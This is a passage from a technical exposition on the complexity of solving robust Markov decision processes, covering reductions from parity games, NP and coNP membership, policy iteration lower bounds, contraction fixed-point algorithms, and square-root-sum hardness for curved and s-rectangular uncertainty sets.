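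Suilen and Pérez show that a polynomial-time algorithm for (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs with $\gamma$ in the input would also solve parity games. Their reduction uses a known link to games with discounted payments:

1. Replace each priority $k$ by a payment of $(-n)^k$ to the first player, where $n$ is the number of vertices. With ten vertices, priorities 0 to 4 become 1, −10, 100, −1,000 and 10,000. A cycle without repeated vertices has at most $n$ of them, so its largest priority outweighs all the lower ones together. The total is positive exactly when that priority is even.
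2. Choose $\gamma$ so close to 1 that discounting cannot change the sign of the result. This makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ exponentially large, but $\gamma$ still has only polynomially many digits.
3. Replace the opponent by nature. Where the opponent could choose among several next vertices, the uncertainty set contains all distributions over them. Nature loses nothing by choosing a corner of this set, which amounts to picking one vertex, as the opponent does.

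The first player wins exactly when the optimal robust value is positive. Each uncertainty set has only one corner per possible next vertex, so the difficulty comes from the discount factor, not the number of corners.

Zhong and Ye use the reduction to explain why their exact linear program is limited to a fixed discount factor. If $\gamma$ is part of the input, an exact linear program that can be constructed and decoded in polynomial time would also give a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games.

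### Short proofs for both answers

The threshold question is whether some policy has a robust value of at least $\kappa$ from the starting state. A question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Suilen and Pérez show that the threshold question is in NP when the uncertainty sets are polytopes given by inequalities and $\gamma$ is part of the input. The proof of a "yes" is a deterministic policy, whose robust value their linear program computes exactly.

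If the input lists the corners of each set, the question is also in coNP, because the robust MDP is then a turn-based stochastic game. One corner for each state-action pair is enough to prove a "no" answer. Fixing these corners leaves an ordinary MDP, and linear programming can confirm that its optimal value is below $\kappa$. Duality guarantees that such corners exist whenever the answer is "no". In the machine example with a threshold of 67, the probabilities 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 prove the answer is "no", because the best policy against them earns 66.9 from G.

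The same proof works for polytopes given by inequalities, although Suilen and Pérez claim only membership in NP for them. The proof uses only one corner per state-action pair, and the coordinates of each corner can be written with polynomially many digits. The threshold question is therefore in both NP and coNP for all rational polytopes. It could be NP-hard only if NP and coNP were equal, which few researchers expect.

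### Policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds

The bound on the number of policy improvements grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a better proof could not make it polynomial when $\gamma$ is part of the input. Howard's policy iteration, the standard version that improves every state at once, can take exponentially many rounds on ordinary MDPs, as Hollanders and colleagues showed in 2012. Zhong and Ye cite this result and their own separate 2026 paper, which proves the same for deterministic transitions. These lower bounds also apply to robust policy iteration, because ordinary MDPs are a special case of robust ones. The 2012 result had already settled whether policy iteration is polynomial when $\gamma$ is part of the input, though Suilen and Pérez call this unknown, citing lecture notes from 2021.

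Linear programming solves the same MDPs in polynomial time, so these lower bounds reflect the limits of a method rather than the difficulty of the problem. The running time also depends on the rule for choosing improvements. Dantzig's rule changes only the most promising action in each round. According to Zhong and Ye, Post and Ye proved in 2015 that the simplex method with this rule is strongly polynomial on deterministic MDPs for every discount factor.

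Examples that take exponentially many rounds may depend on carefully chosen numbers. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) proves that, after small random changes to the input, a variant of strategy iteration runs in polynomial expected time on two-player games without random moves. This helps explain why the method is fast in practice, but the theorem does not cover robust MDPs with random transitions.

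### Finding the fixed point without sweeping

In October 2026, Dorfman and Zwick wrote in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* that there was still no known polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based stochastic games with $\gamma$ in the input. A year earlier, van der Heijden (2025) presented an algorithm for parity games in *Attractors Is All You Need* that takes on the order of $n^2(n+m)$ steps on a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges. But Suilen and Pérez (April 2026) and Zhong and Ye (October 2026) both describe whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time as an open question, so they evidently did not think the preprint settled it.

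Progress came from a more general problem, finding the fixed point of a contraction. Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, consider any map from the $n$-dimensional unit cube to itself that shrinks distances in the maximum norm by at least a factor $1-g$. Their algorithm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the fixed point after at most

$$\left(\log\frac{1}{g\,\varepsilon}\right)^{C\log^2 n}$$

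arithmetic operations and exact evaluations of the map, for some constant $C$. The bound for value iteration grows with $1/g$ itself, but this one depends only on its logarithm.

The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, it moves one of the two opposite faces in every coordinate inward by an eighth of the side length. Shrinking the cube by a factor of $10^{12}$ takes 207 rounds, however small $g$ is. The hard part is choosing faces that can move without cutting off the fixed point. To choose them, the algorithm solves smaller problems that hold about half the coordinates constant. Their solutions give weak evidence about each face, so the algorithm combines many of them by majority vote. Solving these nested problems makes the running time quasipolynomial.

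The robust Bellman operator satisfies the theorem's conditions when the uncertainty sets are rational polytopes:

- If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the operator maps the cube of estimates between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$ to itself. Shifting and scaling turn this cube into the unit cube.
- Rescaling preserves the operator's contraction factor $\gamma$, so the $g$ in the theorem is $1-\gamma$.
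- One linear program per state-action pair evaluates the operator exactly.

Soleymani and Farina apply the theorem to solve simple stochastic games exactly in quasipolynomial time. These are turn-based games with random moves in which one player tries to reach a target. The same month, OpenAI released quasipolynomial algorithms for several kinds of game, including stochastic games with long-run average payments. Those algorithms use the fact that the games' operators preserve order. The robust Bellman operator also preserves order, but Soleymani and Farina's theorem does not require this property.

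### From quasipolynomial to polynomial

In November, Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) went further in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*. They solve two-player discounted games without random moves in a number of operations polynomial in the size of the graph, whatever the discount factor, and extend the result to long-run average payments. Together with the reduction above, this implies that parity games can be solved in polynomial time.

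One of their lemmas matters more for robust MDPs. It gives an algorithm for any map from an $n$-dimensional cube to itself that never increases distances in the maximum norm. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in $n$ and $q$ and finds a point that the map moves by at most $2^{-q}$. It needs the map's values only to polynomially many binary digits.

For a contraction, the method uses the direction in which the map moves each coordinate. Suppose an estimate is furthest from the fixed point in coordinate $i$, at distance $u$. The map brings that coordinate to within $\gamma u$ of its correct value, so the coordinate moves at least $(1-\gamma)u$ in the right direction. Other coordinates may move the wrong way. In the machine example, the estimate $(100,60)$ is about 33 too high for G and 8 too high for B. The robust Bellman operator lowers the value for G to 94.4 but raises the value for B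 to 68.4.

Because it is unknown which coordinate is furthest away, the algorithm combines the directions from many estimates, with a construction that Lu and colleagues adapted from OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Detecting a movement as small as $(1-\gamma)u$ requires only about as many digits as $1-\gamma$ and $u$ have, which is how the method avoids the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

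For (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs with rational polytopes, an exact algorithm now follows:

1. Rescale the robust Bellman operator as above and evaluate it by linear programming.
2. Use the lemma to find an estimate that the operator hardly moves. If it moves the estimate by at most $\rho$, the estimate is within $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$.
3. Make $\rho$ small enough for the earlier rounding argument, which guarantees that the greedy policy is exactly optimal. This takes polynomially many digits even when $\gamma$ is part of the input.
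4. Evaluate that policy with one linear program to get the exact value.

The whole computation takes polynomial time when $\gamma$ is part of the input. This is an inference, since Lu and colleagues mention neither robust MDPs nor parity games. They quote OpenAI's quasipolynomial bound for general stochastic games without noting that their lemma leads to a polynomial one.

Their main theorem is weaker in this respect because it is meant to give a strongly polynomial bound. The bound is $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations for a graph of size $N$ with $k$ random positions, which is polynomial only when $k$ is fixed. For robust MDPs with $\gamma$ in the input, the four steps above do not give a strongly polynomial algorithm, because the number of operations depends on the number of digits in the data. Ordinary MDPs are easier because OpenAI's algorithm solves their linear programs in strongly polynomial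 time for every $\gamma$.

The lemma is not a practical replacement for policy iteration. Its proof bounds the number of queries by a term of order $n^{60}$ times a logarithmic factor, and $n^{60}$ is already about $10^{18}$ for the two-state machine example.

### Curved sets produce square roots

The lemma also helps with curved uncertainty sets, because it needs only approximate evaluations. If a solver can approximate each inner problem in time polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy, the robust value can also be approximated in time polynomial in that number, even for $\gamma$ close to 1. Comparing the robust value exactly with a threshold is harder, because the value may be irrational.

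With an L2 uncertainty set, the worst-case mean can be irrational even when all the data are rational. Suppose an action has two possible next states, worth 1 and 0, and nature chooses their probabilities from an L2 (Euclidean) ball of radius $\delta$ around the nominal distribution. Moving probability $c$ from the first state to the second changes both probabilities by $c$, for a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,c$. Nature can therefore move $\delta/\sqrt2$, which lowers the mean by the same amount. With equal nominal probabilities and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case mean is $0.5-0.1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.429.

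Comparing a sum of many square roots with a fraction is harder than comparing a single square root with one. The square-root-sum problem asks whether the square roots of given positive integers add up to at least a given integer. For example, $\sqrt3+\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{23}$ is about 11.000018, so rounding to four decimal places would not show that it exceeds 11. Nobody has proved that polynomially many digits are always enough to decide the comparison. Asadi and colleagues describe the problem as open since 1976, with no known polynomial-time algorithm and no proof that it is even in NP.

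They show that robust Markov chains with L2 balls are at least as hard, even at a fixed discount. A version of their construction with rewards has three layers, and the example with a threshold of 11 shows how they work:

1. Write each integer as a sum of squares: $3=1+1+1$, $20=16+4$ and $23=16+4+1+1+1$. For each square $x^2$, create two absorbing states worth $x$ and two worth $-x$.
2. For each integer $a$, create a middle state with no reward that leads to its absorbing states with equal nominal probabilities. Give it an L2 radius of 0.05. The nominal mean is zero and the squares of the values add up to $4a$, so nature lowers the mean by $0.05\sqrt{4a}=0.1\sqrt a$.
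3. Let the starting state lead to each middle state with a probability of exactly one third.

With $\gamma=0.9$, the starting state has value $-0.027\,(\sqrt3+\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{23})$, or about −0.2970005. Deciding whether this value is at most −0.297 means deciding whether the sum of the roots is at least 11. For large integers, Asadi and colleagues repeatedly subtract the largest possible square. Each remainder has about half as many digits as the number before it, so there are few terms.

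The result extends to $L_p$ balls for every integer $p>1$, with the corresponding problem for sums of $p$th roots. By Hölder's inequality, an $L_p$ ball lowers a balanced mean like the one above by the radius times the $L_{p/(p-1)}$ norm of the values. For $p=3$, this norm gives numbers of the form $a^{2/3}$ instead of cube roots, but Asadi and colleagues prove that the decision problems for the two kinds of sums are polynomial-time equivalent. This difficulty does not arise for L1 and L∞ balls because they are polytopes, so their worst distributions are rational.

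The same difficulty arises with Iyengar's quadratic sets. When $k$ next states have equal nominal probabilities, the quadratic set of size $k\delta^2$ is exactly the L2 ball of radius $\delta$, so the construction works without any other change.

Asadi and colleagues give an upper bound by showing that the threshold question for robust Markov chains with these $L_p$ balls is in the existential theory of the reals. This class contains the problems that reduce to asking whether some real numbers satisfy a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities. It includes NP and lies within PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. They prove the bound by combining the optimality conditions for nature's choice with the Bellman equations, all of which are polynomial because $p$ is a constant integer. The conditions for relative-entropy balls contain logarithms,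 so this argument does not cover them.

### Linked actions produce irrational policies

With s-rectangular sets, values can be irrational even if every set is a polytope. Suppose a planner repeatedly chooses between two actions, and nature chooses one number $x$ between 0 and 1 that determines both success probabilities. The first action succeeds with probability $x$, earning 1 and letting the process continue. The second succeeds with probability $1-x$, earning 1 and ending the process. A failure earns nothing and ends the process.

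A planner who always takes the same action earns nothing, because nature makes that action fail. Let $V$ be the optimal robust value, and suppose the planner takes the first action with probability $q$. Nature minimises

$$q\,x\,(1+\gamma V)+(1-q)(1-x).$$

The best $q$ makes this the same for every $x$, which requires $q(1+\gamma V)=1-q$. The planner then earns $V=1-q$, and substituting for $q$ gives

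$$\gamma V^2+(2-\gamma)V-1=0.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, the positive solution is the irrational number $V=(\sqrt{481}-11)/18$, or about 0.607. The only optimal policy takes the first action with probability $1-V$, about 0.393, which is also irrational.

Zhong and Ye prove that s-rectangular problems with rational data can have an irrational value and a unique, irrational optimal policy. A linear program with rational data has a rational solution if it has any, so no such program can give that value or policy through a rational linear formula, even when the discount factor is fixed. Zhong and Ye's exact representation therefore cannot extend to all s-rectangular sets.

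Sums of square roots reappear here as well. Let the first action's success pay $c$ and the second's pay $d$. At $\gamma=0.81$, the same calculation gives

$$V=\frac{\sqrt{(c+0.01d)(c+3.61d)}-c-0.19d}{1.62}.$$

For any integer $a>1$, we can choose positive rational payments that make the product under the root equal to $a$. For $a=3$, $c=179/180$ and $d=5/9$ work. If a starting state leads to many such problems with equal probability, its value depends on the sum of their roots. The exact threshold question for s-rectangular polytopes is therefore at least as hard as the square-root-sum problem, even at this fixed discount.

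Suilen and Pérez show that the question is in PSPACE. They express it as the statement that there are real-valued action probabilities and values such that, for all of nature's permitted choices, the Bellman inequalities hold and the starting value is at least $\kappa$. Algorithms can decide whether such statements about real numbers are true using only polynomial memory, provided the number of switches between "there are" and "for all" is fixed.

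Linear programming duality improves this bound. Once the action probabilities and values are fixed, nature minimises a linear function over a polytope in each state. The "for all" condition holds exactly when suitable multipliers exist, as in the linear program for one policy. Adding these multipliers to the unknowns leaves only existential quantifiers, so the question is in the existential theory of the reals. The problem is still not a linear program, because it multiplies the unknown action probabilities by the unknown values.

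If the values are given, those products become linear, and one linear program per state evaluates the s-rectangular Bellman operator exactly. This operator is also a $\gamma$-contraction in the maximum norm, so by the lemma of Lu and colleagues, its fixed point can be approximated in time polynomial in the input length and the number of digits requested, even when $\gamma$ is part of the input.
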